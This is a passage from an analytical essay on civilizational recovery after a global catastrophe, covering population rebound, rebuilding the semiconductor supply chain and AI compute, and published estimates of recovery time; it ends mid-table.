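Rodriguez expects survivors' numbers to rebound quickly. Two chapters in the book *Essays on Longtermism* give reasons to doubt this. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears note that about two thirds of people already live in countries where women have too few children to replace the population, and that nothing guarantees birth rates will rise again as populations shrink. If 80 million survivors averaged 1.5 children per woman, their population would fall to eight million in about 200 years, even if child mortality stayed as low as it is today. Geruso and Spears also argue that technological progress depends on population, because fewer people have fewer new ideas.

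Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue from standard population models that whether a population grows back to its old level depends on what determines births. It recovers if parents have more surviving children when there is more land per person. If the number of surviving children per parent doesn't depend on land, a catastrophe that kills 99% of people leaves every later generation 99% smaller than it would have been.

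The best reply is that survivors would mostly be farmers, and farmers have usually had large families. In several parts of the world, cemeteries dating from after people took up farming contain a larger share of young skeletons than earlier ones, which suggests that births rose. Birth rates fell in modern times as people moved to cities, sent their children to school, got reliable contraception and saw fewer of their children die. A collapse would reverse much of this change. Settlers in colonial North America had plenty of land, and their numbers doubled about every 25 years, mainly through births. At that rate, eight million people would become 80 million in about 83 years.

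Colonial America is a generous comparison, because it had trade, tools and new arrivals from Europe. England also had plenty of land per person after the Black Death, but plague kept returning and the population didn't regain its old level until the 17th century. At 0.04% a year, the average growth rate between 10,000 BC and AD 1700, eight million people would take almost 5,800 years to reach 80 million. Survivors should do better than that, because most of that growth happened after farmers had already filled the land they knew how to use, but disease or war could still add centuries to a recovery.

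Geruso and Spears's worry seems more serious for a later stage of recovery. Survivors who rebuilt cities, schools and medicine might also return to small families, perhaps when there were only 200 million of them. They would then have fewer researchers than the 20th century had and fewer customers for anything expensive to develop. Until they caught up with the old technology, though, they would mostly be relearning what others had already worked out, which should take fewer people than discovering it did.

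## Advanced chips: rebuilding the hardest supply chain

Survivors who had regained steel, electricity and industrial chemistry would live roughly as people did in the 1940s. They still couldn't build advanced AI, which runs on processors with tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. No country today can make these processors alone. According to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), war alone could stop production by destroying the chip factories or the only site in the world that makes a critical part. A worldwide collapse would probably destroy the whole supply chain at once.

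### From quartz to a wafer

A chip starts as quartz, which is silicon and oxygen. In an arc furnace, carbon removes the oxygen and leaves silicon that is about 98 or 99% pure. That is good enough for alloys, but a chip needs silicon 99.9999999% pure, with about one foreign atom in a billion. Refiners turn the crude silicon into a liquid compound, distil it repeatedly, and turn it back into solid silicon on hot rods. Distillation is an old technique, and the hard part is keeping contaminants out.

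Workers grow a crystal by melting the pure silicon in a quartz crucible, dipping in a small seed crystal and pulling it out slowly (American Ceramic Society). The melt is hotter than 1,400°C, so impurities in the crucible can end up in the silicon. The best quartz for crucibles comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, a US Geological Survey summary, puts its purity above 99.999%. Early tests of newly announced Chinese deposits found 99.995 to 99.998%, which means at least two to five times as many impurities.

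Losing Spruce Pine's quartz would make chips more expensive but not impossible to make. A hurricane stopped work there in 2024. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and several other chipmakers expected no serious disruption because they had enough in stock, according to the minerals consultancy Project Blue. Those stocks wouldn't last survivors for decades, but Goodin notes that quartz grown in factories can replace the mined kind. It costs about $200 a kilogram, compared with about $12 for the most expensive mined quartz. Another way to make silicon crystals, in use since the 1950s, melts a narrow band of a silicon rod and needs no crucible.

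Machines then slice the crystal into wafers 12 inches across and polish them. From this point on, dust is a serious problem. The energy writer Alice Friedemann, drawing on textbooks from 2001 and 2004, says that city air has about five million particles per cubic foot and that the air for some steps can have only one. A person walking briskly sheds 7.5 million particles a minute. Processing a wafer may take several thousand steps and up to four months, and a power cut can ruin every wafer in the factory.

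With that many steps, small errors add up. Suppose a chip goes through 1,000 steps and any mistake ruins it. If each step works 99% of the time, about one chip in 23,000 survives. At 99.9% the share is 37%, and at 99.99% it is 90%. A factory with all the right machines can therefore produce almost no working chips until its staff learn to run them.

### Printing with extreme ultraviolet light

To print a circuit, a factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film called photoresist and projects the circuit's pattern onto it. This is lithography. The narrowest line a machine can print in one exposure is about

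k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the process and is about 0.3 at best. The finest deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. They can print lines of about 43 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, which gives about 12. Chipmakers call their processes "7 nm" or "5 nm", but these names no longer match the size of anything on the chip.

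EUV light is very hard to make. A generator shoots droplets of molten tin into a vacuum chamber. Semiconductor Technology from A to Z gives their width as about 0.02 millimetres, and the Dutch company ASML gives their speed as 70 metres per second. Laser pulses hit 50,000 droplets a second. One pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger pulse then turns it into a plasma that gives off the light.

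Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% remains after ten reflections. ASML says each mirror must be positioned to within a nanometre, and the German company Zeiss takes months to make them.

ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. Each weighs 180 tons and costs about $250 million, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, report that each machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML has 5,100 suppliers, though many of them sell it ordinary goods and services. ASML started its EUV programme in 1997, according to the company's *Making EUV*. It had a working prototype in 2001, but chips made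 with its EUV machines didn't go on sale until 2019.

### Etching, doping and packaging

After printing, the factory etches the wafer with reactive gases, which cut into it wherever the photoresist is gone. Other machines lay down films a few atoms thick. These tools are very precise, but several companies make them, and Low and colleagues report that factories in China increasingly buy Chinese-made tools.

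Doping means adding a little boron or phosphorus to change how the silicon conducts electricity. In a modern factory, an ion implanter fires the atoms into the wafer at a speed that controls how deep they go. Chipmakers in the 1960s baked wafers in a furnace with boron or phosphorus vapour, which is cruder but much easier.

The factory repeats this cycle of printing, etching and adding material dozens of times, then cuts up the wafer and packages the chips. Nearly all high-end processors sit on layers of an insulating film made by the Japanese company Ajinomoto. AI processors also need stacks of very fast memory, and three companies make nearly all of it.

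Having a single supplier doesn't prove that a product is hard to copy. Ajinomoto has few rivals partly because its customers are happy with the film. ASML's monopoly on EUV machines is better evidence of difficulty, because Nikon and Canon had decades of lithography experience and still didn't bring one to market.

### Copying a bomb and copying a machine

Much of this work depends on tacit knowledge. The best-known study of how losing such knowledge could affect an advanced technology is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995). It argues that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, people would partly have to reinvent the bomb, even with textbooks to work from.

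The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarizes the main evidence. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but copying the bomb took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to design the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

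We can't tell how much of the Soviet delay came from missing skills, because the country had been wrecked by war and also had to build a plutonium industry. Both countries succeeded, so although their experience suggests that copying can take about as long as inventing, even with good drawings, it doesn't suggest that people who keep trying will fail. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that somebody willing to take short cuts might build a crude bomb fairly quickly.

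China's attempt to build its own EUV machine is a closer comparison. Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but hadn't yet made a working chip. The team included former ASML engineers, and people who knew the project said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. About 100 recent graduates were taking apart and reassembling parts from lithography machines.

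The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Low and colleagues forecast large-scale commercial production, a harder milestone, for 2037 to 2039, by adding 12 to 14 years to the date of the prototype based on ASML's history. In October 2026 a Chinese startup showed a light source with an output of just over 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Commercial machines use several hundred watts. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within a decade.

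China is further along with older machines. Low and colleagues used base rates to forecast that Chinese DUV machines would be in large-scale use for 7 nm chips around 2035. A few weeks after they published, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported that a Shanghai company had begun mass production of DUV machines that use water in the same way. The report relies on an unnamed source, and production comes before large-scale use, but it is some reason to think the forecast date is too late.

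After a collapse, survivors might find some of the hundreds of EUV machines that ASML has shipped. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers who had one could learn a good deal about its parts and layout, but much less about how to make the parts work together or maintain the machine. Chinese engineers trying to copy the machine can hire ASML veterans and buy second-hand components. Survivors could do neither after a generation or two, so they would probably take longer to copy it.

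When experienced people do move, chipmaking can move with them. TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in 2020, blamed a shortage of skilled workers for delays, brought technicians from Taiwan and began production in late 2024. Even a company with its own experts, all the suppliers it needed and plenty of money took more than four years. Moats (2025) writes in *The push to restore semiconductor manufacturing faces a labor crisis* that the industry is expected to need 300,000 engineers by 2030. Moats runs a university department that was about to launch a degree in the subject, so he had a reason to stress the shortage, but TSMC's delays suggest the shortage was real.

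### A chip from a garage

Simple chips are far easier to make. Sam Zeloof, an American student, made a chip with six transistors in his parents' garage in 2018 and one with 100 transistors in 2021. He printed the patterns with a projector and a microscope. The smallest features were about a hundredth of a millimetre wide, roughly the same as on the Intel 4004, the first commercial microprocessor, released in 1971. University students make similar devices in laboratory courses.

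Zeloof bought his wafers and pure chemicals, so he skipped refining and crystal growing, and few of his finished chips worked perfectly. But he showed that one careful person with written instructions and old equipment can print, etch and dope silicon at the scale used in 1971. Survivors with a modest electronics industry should be able to do better, and simple chips would be valuable in radios, telephone exchanges and machine tools.

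The chips that AI needs are far denser than the 4004, which had about 190 transistors per square millimetre. In *A world without 14 nanometres*, Hunn puts the density at about 1 million transistors per square millimetre twenty years ago and 300 million with the latest process. Hunn doubts that people could easily recover the knowledge of how to make such chips once they had lost it.

### How many chips would AI take?

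Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers over and over until the model gives good answers. Suppose this takes 10²⁶ operations, about as many as some of the largest models of 2025 took. One chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need

10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹¹ seconds,

or about 3,200 years at full use. If 100,000 chips share the work, it takes 12 days. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so it would be more like a month. At 10⁹ operations a second, the same job takes about 3.2 billion chip-years.

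| Chip | Light used to print it | Operations per second | Chip-years for 10²⁶ operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intel 4004 (1971) | Mercury lamp | 10⁵ | 32 trillion |
| Desktop processor (about 1999) | DUV, 248 nm | 10⁹ | 3.2 billion |
| Graphics chip (about 2008) | DUV, 193 nm | 10¹² | 3.2 million |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | DUV, 193 nm, with water | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10,000 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | EUV for the finest layers | 10¹⁵ | 3,200 |

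The speeds are rough, and the comparison flatters the 4004, which handled only four bits at a time.

TSMC made the A100 chip without EUV, by printing several patterns in turn to get finer lines, and companies trained leading AI models on it in 2022. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the American think tank CSIS, says that only EUV makes the most advanced AI systems possible, which may be true of the newest ones. Gilli and colleagues point out that printing several patterns produces more faulty chips and is hard to scale up, but survivors could accept those drawbacks. With about three times as many chips, they could do without the EUV machine, the most difficult in the whole supply chain.

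Even chips from 2008 might be enough. About 320,000 of them would finish the job in ten years, using around 50 megawatts, a little less than a large arc furnace uses. These chips had little memory, and linking so many together would waste much of their speed, so the real number might be several times higher. Using processors from 1999, the job would take 320 million of them running for ten years, roughly three years of the world's PC production at the time, and about 8 gigawatts. A rich world of several billion people could conceivably do that, but 80 million survivors couldn't.

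### Would known algorithms help?

Survivors who had the right papers would know how to design an AI model, which took researchers decades to work out. The central ideas fit in a few dozen pages. The survivors could also skip most of the failed experiments, which use a large share of an AI company's computing power.

The final training run is harder to shrink. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing a language model needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, a rate that would cut it a thousandfold in less than seven years. But the models that took 10²⁶ operations already used most of these improvements, so survivors would benefit only from methods published later or ones they found themselves. Some methods also save much less computing on small models than on large ones.

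Survivors would also need trillions of words of training text. Most of the text companies use today is on disks that would have failed by then, so survivors might have to scan printed books. Better methods might reduce the computing needed tenfold or a hundredfold, but that is a guess. Even with a hundredfold reduction, training would take 3.2 million 1999-era processors running for ten years, which is a lot for a small society.

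A saved model would help more, because survivors wouldn't have to train it again. A model with eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, fits in about five gigabytes and needs roughly 16 billion operations to write each word or part of a word. A 1999 processor with enough memory could run it at about three words a minute. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes, and the film that GitHub stored on Svalbard could hold around forty of them.

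Survivors would have to find such an archive and build equipment to read it, and the models people can download in late 2026 may not be able to do most human intellectual work. But a society that had only regained the computers of about 2008 could run many copies of these models and use them to help design better chips.

### What would still work after a collapse in late 2026?

Survivors with electricity could at first use the billions of phones and computers that people already own and the millions of AI chips that companies have installed. One H100 draws about 700 watts, and a server with eight of them takes about 10 kilowatts, nearly twice the average output of one of Rodriguez's windmills. The same windmill could run about a hundred laptops. Large data centres would probably lose power within a few years. Gas turbine plants, for instance, need important parts replaced every few years,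 according to *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025). Data centres near hydroelectric dams might keep running for longer.

There is little evidence about how long advanced chips last. Meta reported in 2024 that during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times. If every fault had destroyed a chip, the loss would be about 9% a year. At that rate, a stock of a million chips would fall to about 9,000 after 50 years and 80 after a century. Some of those faults were probably temporary, so the true loss may be lower.

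Chips that sit unused in a dry place should last longer, but nobody has stored one for a century. Hobbyists have restored computers from the 1960s, including one built for the Apollo programme, but their wiring was far thicker than that in modern chips. Other parts may fail first, leaving a working processor on a board that won't start. Fans seize up, capacitors dry out, and the flash memory that holds a computer's start-up instructions slowly loses its charge.

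AI models could help people rebuild for as long as the computers running them lasted. A small model can run on a good laptop without the internet. Unlike a manual, it can answer follow-up questions, and some models can suggest what is wrong with a broken pump from a photograph. But models make mistakes, which could be fatal to someone following instructions for distilling acid, and they can offer little help with skills that nobody has written down or filmed. Nobody seems to have tested whether a group cut off from suppliers could rebuild a trade with an offline model, so it is hard to say how much time one would save.

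*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) suggests preparing "recovery kits", which are physical or digital collections of essential knowledge. A sealed laptop with an AI model and a solar panel would count. If recovery took centuries, though, the laptop would stop working long before anyone could replace it. The best use of a surviving model might be to have it write practical manuals in the first few years, for people to check and print on good paper.

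### The second climb

The first transistor worked in 1947, the first microprocessor went on sale in 1971, and the A100 came out in 2020. If copying takes about as long as inventing, as it did with the Soviet bomb, survivors would need about 73 years to get from 1940s industry to chips like the A100.

Survivors could develop advanced chips faster than we did because they would know what works. The first transistors were made of germanium, and it took years for silicon to replace it. ASML tried xenon for its light source before it settled on tin. Survivors could skip both detours, and they could study old chips under a microscope. With peace, good records and a large population, they might need only 40 years.

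Money is the main reason rebuilding could take longer. The first time, each stage of chip development had paying customers, who bought hearing aids, missiles, calculators, home computers and then phones. TSMC planned to spend $65 billion on its first three factories in Arizona, or about $22 billion each. Excluding research, one such factory costs less than $3 per person when spread over eight billion people, but about $270 per person when spread over 80 million. ASML needed investment from TSMC, Intel and Samsung to get through more than a decade without a commercial EUV machine.

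East Germany shows how badly a small economy can struggle to make advanced chips. It had fewer than 17 million people, spent billions of marks on microelectronics and smuggled in Western equipment. In 1988 it presented prototypes of a one-megabit memory chip, which Japanese factories were already making by the million, but it never mass-produced the chip. Survivors of a collapse could take as long as they needed, whereas East Germany was trying to catch up with rivals that kept improving, and it ceased to exist in 1990.

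A recovering society might have to wait until its population was large enough to support advanced chipmaking, though much of that growth could happen while it was still rebuilding farms and steelworks. If small families kept the population near 200 million, progress could stall because nobody would pay for the next generation of chips. This is the most plausible way for chips to become a permanent barrier, but the stall would have to last. A society stuck with 2008-level chips could still build advanced AI by running more of them for longer, and one stuck with 1985-level chips would have thousands of years in which a government, an army or a rich enthusiast could pay for the next step.

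No step in making chips depends on a material that a collapse would use up, and people have already worked out every step. Chips are therefore much more likely to delay advanced AI than to prevent it. A reasonable guess is that rebuilding the chip industry would take 50 to 200 years after survivors had regained the industry of the 1940s, and longer if the population stayed small. The upper end is especially uncertain because nobody has had to rebuild an advanced industry without an industrial world to buy from.

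## Estimates of how long recovery would take

Rebuilding the chip industry would be the last part of a much longer recovery. Only a few people have published work estimating how long most or all of that recovery would take, and their estimates range from about 100 years to 33,000 years.

The most detailed estimate is in the draft by Rodriguez, who warned that parts of it were probably "substantially wrong". She released it because other researchers had already built on it in private and she wanted readers to be able to check it. Her calculation is simple enough to reproduce, and a few of her guesses affect the result far more than the rest.

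### From farming to industry, but faster

Rodriguez assumes a collapse so deep that survivors lose industry and farming and live by hunting and gathering. She expects farming to return within years if the climate is stable, so nearly all of the recovery time is spent getting from farming to industry. She assumes that industrialization has the same small probability every year and comes, on average, 10,000 years after farming returns. Under these assumptions, there is a 90% chance that it would come between 500 and 30,000 years after farming returns.

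Her pessimistic case is that Britain got lucky, and that only one run in ten would have industrialized as early as ours did. With a constant yearly chance, the share of runs that have industrialized after t years is

1 − e^(−t/R)

where R is the average wait. For that share to be 10% after 10,000 years, R has to be about 95,000 years, which she gives as 90,000. Her main case is a little less consistent. She says she chose the average so that half the runs would have industrialized by now, but that takes about 14,400 years instead of 10,000.

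Survivors would have advantages over the first farmers, and a few disadvantages. Rodriguez guesses a multiplier for each one's effect on the speed of recovery, where 2 means twice as fast and 0.5 means half as fast.

| What differs the second time | Effect on speed |
| --- | --- |
| Materials: scarcer resources, but also ruins and scrap | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Knowledge from books and memory | 1.1 to 2 |
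| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 |
| Institutions and values | 5 to 10 |
| Attitudes to technology | 0.9 to 1 |
| All five multiplied together | 2.7 to 90 |

She writes in a footnote that she added the factors, but adding them gives 8.6 to 17.5. Only multiplying them gives her published range of roughly 3 to 90. If the average wait was 10,000 years the first time, it would be between about 100 years (10,000 ÷ 90) and about 3,700 years (10,000 ÷ 2.7) the second time. If it was 90,000 years the first time, the range would be 1,000 to 33,000 years.

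These are averages, so a recovery could easily be shorter or longer. If the average wait is 3,700 years, there is still a 5% chance of waiting more than 11,000.

In another way, her range may be too wide, because recovery takes 3,700 years only if all five factors are at their worst, and 100 years only if all are at their best. If the factors varied independently, and each of her ranges had a 90% chance of containing the true value, the combined speed-up would probably be between 6.5 and 38 times, and recovery would take about 270 to 1,500 years on average. But the factors are probably correlated. If a collapse left only a few scattered villages, survivors would lose skills, institutions and population growth all at once, so the wider range seems safer.

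Rodriguez writes about regaining current technology, but the 10,000 years cover only the wait for an industrial revolution. Survivors would still need to reach the industry of the 1940s, and then perhaps spend another 50 to 200 years learning to make advanced chips. The extra time would hardly change a recovery of 3,700 years, but it could more than double one of 100 years.

### Institutions do most of the work

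If each factor is set to the middle of its range (the geometric mean), multiplying them together makes recovery about 16 times as fast as the first time, so it takes around 640 years. Without the factor for institutions, recovery is 2.2 times as fast and takes about 4,500 years. Whether the estimate is centuries or millennia therefore depends mainly on the value guessed for institutions, which Rodriguez calls "very speculative".

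She argues that institutions and values outlast tools. Many of our norms have religious roots thousands of years old, and Western political institutions still resemble Roman ones. She also asks how much faster people would have got through the Middle Ages if they had understood and used the scientific method.

The point about science is persuasive, but survivors could learn the scientific method from a book, so it arguably belongs under knowledge. The evidence that useful institutions would survive is thinner. Courts, banks and universities need people who can pay for them and enforce their rules. Bad institutions can last a long time too, as serfdom did in much of Europe. Her main range assumes that survivors' institutions would speed up recovery at least fivefold. If they might halve its pace instead, the slow end of that range would be 37,000 years.

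Haydn Belfield, a researcher who discussed recovery with Rodriguez while she was writing, summarized his own chapter on collapse and recovery in a comment on the transcript of Happier World's video *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?* He thinks an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but can't be ruled out. He is more concerned that the political and ethical systems dominating a rebuilt world could be much worse for later progress than today's. If his concern is justified, institutions, the largest factor in Rodriguez's estimate, are also one of the least certain.

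Her factor for knowledge, by contrast, looks low, because it assumes that books and memory would at most double the speed of recovery. A commenter on her draft thought survivors could get from hunting and gathering back to industry in about 200 years, with 100 to reach something like ancient Athens and another 100 to copy the machines described in old books. The commenter argued that most of the time in history was spent inventing things, and that rulers would pay for the work if they knew they could have cannons in 50 years and bombers in 100.

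Rodriguez found some support for the idea that knowledge would speed recovery. In Wiblin and Harris's podcast interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (2021), she said she had found only one case, a Cold War missile design, in which people wanted a technology and had some idea of how it worked but couldn't reproduce it. If knowledge made recovery ten times as fast, her middle estimate would fall from 640 years to about 95.

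That is probably too fast. A drawing of an aircraft is of little use to a town without aluminium, fuel or machine tools, and the workshops that supply these depend on one another and on a large market. Another commenter suggested basing estimates on countries that caught up with richer ones. China, one of the fastest, cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in roughly 50 years. But it could buy machines abroad, which survivors of a worldwide collapse couldn't do.

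The population factor depends on how fast the survivors' numbers would grow. In the interview, Rodriguez said that a population that had lost 90% of its people could regain its old size in about 100 years at the record growth rate of the 1960s, or in about 240 years at a slower rate typical of farmers. The slower rate is almost 1% a year, which is possible where land is plentiful but is not a cautious assumption.

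### A race against extinction

Even a recovery that would happen eventually could come too late, if an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption killed everyone first. Rodriguez treats this as a race. Suppose survivors have a chance of 1/R of recovering in any year and a chance of 1/E of dying out, so that R and E are the average waits for recovery and extinction. The probability that recovery comes first is its share of the two chances combined:

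P = (1/R) ÷ (1/R + 1/E) = E ÷ (E + R)

If extinction takes 14,000 years on average and recovery takes 10,000, then P is 14,000 ÷ 24,000, or 58%, which matches the figure in her table.

The extinction figures come from *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019), which bases its estimates on our species having survived for at least 200,000 years. With a constant yearly risk μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). The chance of our species lasting this long would have been about one in a million if the natural risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, and one in ten if it were 1 in 87,000. The genus *Homo* has survived for about two million years, so by the same one-in-ten threshold its yearly risk is probably below 1 in 870,000.

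The table shows, for each of these risks, the chance that recovery comes first. Rodriguez used the 14,000 and 870,000 columns but not the one between them.

| Average wait for recovery | Extinction in 14,000 years | In 87,000 years | In 870,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 years | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 3,300 years | 81% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 10,000 years | 58% | 90% | 99% |
| 30,000 years | 32% | 74% | 97% |
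| 300,000 years | 4% | 22% | 74% |

Her headline result, a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery, comes from the last column. The 97% assumes that recovery takes 30,000 years, which is her pessimistic estimate of 90,000 years divided by a speed-up factor rounded to 3. The bottom row is close to the case in which survivors lose farming and miss the present warm period. Baum and colleagues thought this might delay recovery by about 300,000 years. Over a delay that long, there would be a real chance that natural disasters cause human extinction.

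She was right to base her headline on the last column. The 14,000-year figure is the average wait under a risk so high that our survival almost rules it out, so it is a poor estimate of the risk we face. Even 870,000 years may be too short, because Snyder-Beattie and colleagues were looking for the highest risk that fits the record, and the true risk could be much lower.

A possible objection is that people can only look back on a long history if their ancestors survived, however great the danger was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could bias their results. In their simplest model, it changes the limits by less than a factor of two, because a species that survived great danger long enough to develop science would usually have done so quickly, and would look back on a short history. The bias becomes severe only if a species like ours takes a nearly fixed time, close to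 200,000 years, to develop science, which the researchers think is implausible.

A limit based on our ancestors applies less clearly to survivors of a collapse. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports Seth Baum's warning that the limit ignores how natural threats might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilization. This matters less for scattered farmers, who would have no power grid. But survivors might live with an engineered disease or a damaged climate, and the limit doesn't cover dangers that people create. If these dangers raised the risk of extinction to 1 in 10,000 a year, and recovery took 640 years on average, survivors would still have a 94% chance of recovering before they went extinct.

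The answer is also nearly the same if recovery time is fixed rather than random. If recovery always took exactly 30,000 years, the chance of surviving that long would be e^(−30,000/870,000), which is also 97%.

### What if recovery is impossible?

The race formula assumes that survivors have some chance of recovering every year, however small, so given enough time they are certain to succeed. In one row of Rodriguez's table, only the end of life on Earth, in about a billion years, could stop them, and every entry is 100%. The formula can describe a delay so long that humanity dies out first, but not a permanent barrier to recovery, such as a shortage of fuel.

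Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that such a barrier exists, and accepts Rodriguez's 97% if it doesn't. The total chance of recovery is then

0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 87%.

Of the 13% chance of failure, 10 points come from the barrier and only about 3 from losing the race. Raising the chance of winning the race from 97% to 99.99% would increase the overall chance of success only to 90%. A small change in the probability assigned to a barrier therefore affects the estimate of whether advanced AI would ever arrive more than all the work on recovery times does.

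A long wait would be a reason to suspect a barrier to recovery. If recovery, when possible, takes 640 years on average, only about 4% of recoveries take more than 2,000 years. An observer who initially thought there was a 10% chance of a barrier should raise that to about 72% after 2,000 years without recovery.

Rodriguez describes one possible barrier to recovery, a trap in which a small population has few new ideas and grows barely enough food, so nobody risks a harvest on an untested method. A commenter on her draft added that costly fuel and minerals could hold economic growth below population growth, so people would multiply without getting richer. The commenter also listed a less stable climate and a disease that prevents dense settlement. They guessed that a global catastrophe would cut humanity's long-term potential by something like 10%, which includes both the risk that people never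 recover and the risk that they recover with worse values.

People have escaped the food trap before, with much less knowledge than survivors would have. The trap could be permanent only if something has changed since then, such as the fuel supply or the climate. For a collapse in the next few decades, 10% seems too high for the chance that a fuel shortage would make the trap permanent, because there is still coal in the ground and people could make charcoal. The chance of a barrier that nobody has thought of is harder to estimate, and Rodriguez lists resource shortages she doesn't know about among the reasons she might be wrong.

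MacAskill's estimate of the chance of recovery is higher than the one in this example. In an essay on whether a rebuilt civilization would face the same dangers again, he considers a catastrophe that kills 99.9% of people and leaves eight million. He puts the chance that humanity eventually regains today's technology at "well over 95%". He sets no deadline, so the remaining chance of less than 5% covers both losing the race and every kind of barrier. The sketch by Baum and colleagues gave industry similar chances of returning and never returning, which implies a chance of failure many times higher. The gap is too wide for different guesses about speed to explain, and comes mostly from disagreement over whether Britain's industrial revolution was a fluke.

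### Jehn's 5,000 years

Jehn estimates that it would take about 5,000 years to get from hunting and gathering to a modern developed country, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Without guessing at speed-ups, he adds up how long each of three steps has typically taken: about 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to get from early farming to a complex preindustrial society, and 500 to industrialize.

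For farming, he relies partly on a review of archaeology in the Near East, where about 2,000 years passed between the first attempts at farming and established farms. He also uses *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024), which traced the rise and fall of populations in 16 regions over 30,000 years. Larger populations leave more charcoal, bone and other remains that archaeologists can date, so a drop in the number of dated remains suggests a drop in population. The team fitted a growth curve to each region and found 154 downturns, periods when the numbers fell clearly below the curve. The median downturn lasted 98 years, and 29 lasted more than 500.

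Jehn treats the downturns as a rough guide to how long a society takes to return to a higher level of organization, but the data give only limited support for this. In 86% of downturns, the population measure ended lower than it started, often because another downturn interrupted the recovery. Only about a third of the downturns reduced the measure by more than half, so most were much milder than a catastrophe that kills 90% or 99% of people. One downturn in the Near East took 2,070 years to reach its lowest point.

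Population and technology can also recover at different speeds. Greeks stopped writing after their Bronze Age palaces fell around 1200 BC, and started again about 400 years later with an alphabet adapted from the Phoenicians. A count of radiocarbon dates would not show that writing had been lost or recovered.

Riris and colleagues also found that regions with more frequent downturns withstood later ones better and recovered from them faster. Jehn suggests that modern civilization, which has had little practice with downturns, might recover more slowly. That is possible, but those regions had practice in coping with trouble such as drought, which is very different from rebuilding a steelworks.

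Jehn's step from early farming to complex states has better evidence. *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution* (Wand and Hoyer 2022, published in PNAS Nexus in 2024) uses Seshat, a database of past societies. Seshat's researchers combine nine features, including population, layers of government, writing and money, into one score for each century. Wand and Hoyer aligned the records of different regions at the century when each first crossed a threshold between low and high scores (500 BC for central Italy). The aligned records followed a similar S-shaped curve, with a fast rise that took about 2,500 years, or about 4,000 when more of the slow beginning and end is counted.

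The 2,500 years is how long regions that crossed the threshold took to reach it, so it doesn't measure the chance that a region will succeed. Wand and Hoyer started with 35 regions and dropped 12 that never crossed the threshold, including all of those in Oceania and Australia. Some of the 12 might have crossed it later, since their records covered only about six centuries on average, compared with nearly 60 for the others.

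Outside help mattered too. In most regions the rise spanned several cultures, and conquerors or neighbours often brought new ways of doing things. The rise took more than 4,000 years in the Middle Yellow River Valley in China and the Kachi Plain in Pakistan, two of the places where states arose without any to copy. Survivors of a worldwide collapse might have no advanced neighbours either.

Jehn bases his last step on how the share of workers in farming fell as European countries industrialized. He dates the start of the decline to around 1500 and allows 300 years of slow change, followed by 200 years of fast change.

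Adding up these three steps leaves out the time between them. Central Italy crossed the Seshat threshold in 500 BC, but Italy didn't industrialize until the 19th century, about 2,300 years later. Getting from the first farms to today took more than 11,000 years, over twice Jehn's total of 5,000, even though his total starts before farming. His estimate is therefore too short for people who had to repeat history unaided. But it also makes no allowance for what survivors could learn from books and machines, which makes it too long. Nobody knows which error is larger.

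The figure also assumes that recovery succeeds. Jehn thinks people would probably return to a preindustrial society within a few thousand years if the planet were still in reasonable shape, but he is quite unsure whether they would get further. Survivors who had kept farming, towns and writing would start close to his last step, so his method gives about 500 years for them. That is near the middle of Rodriguez's main range, although she assumes a much deeper collapse.

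### How independent are these estimates?

The sources mostly agree that recovery is likely, but they don't all start or finish in the same place.

| Source | Starting point | Endpoint | Method | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
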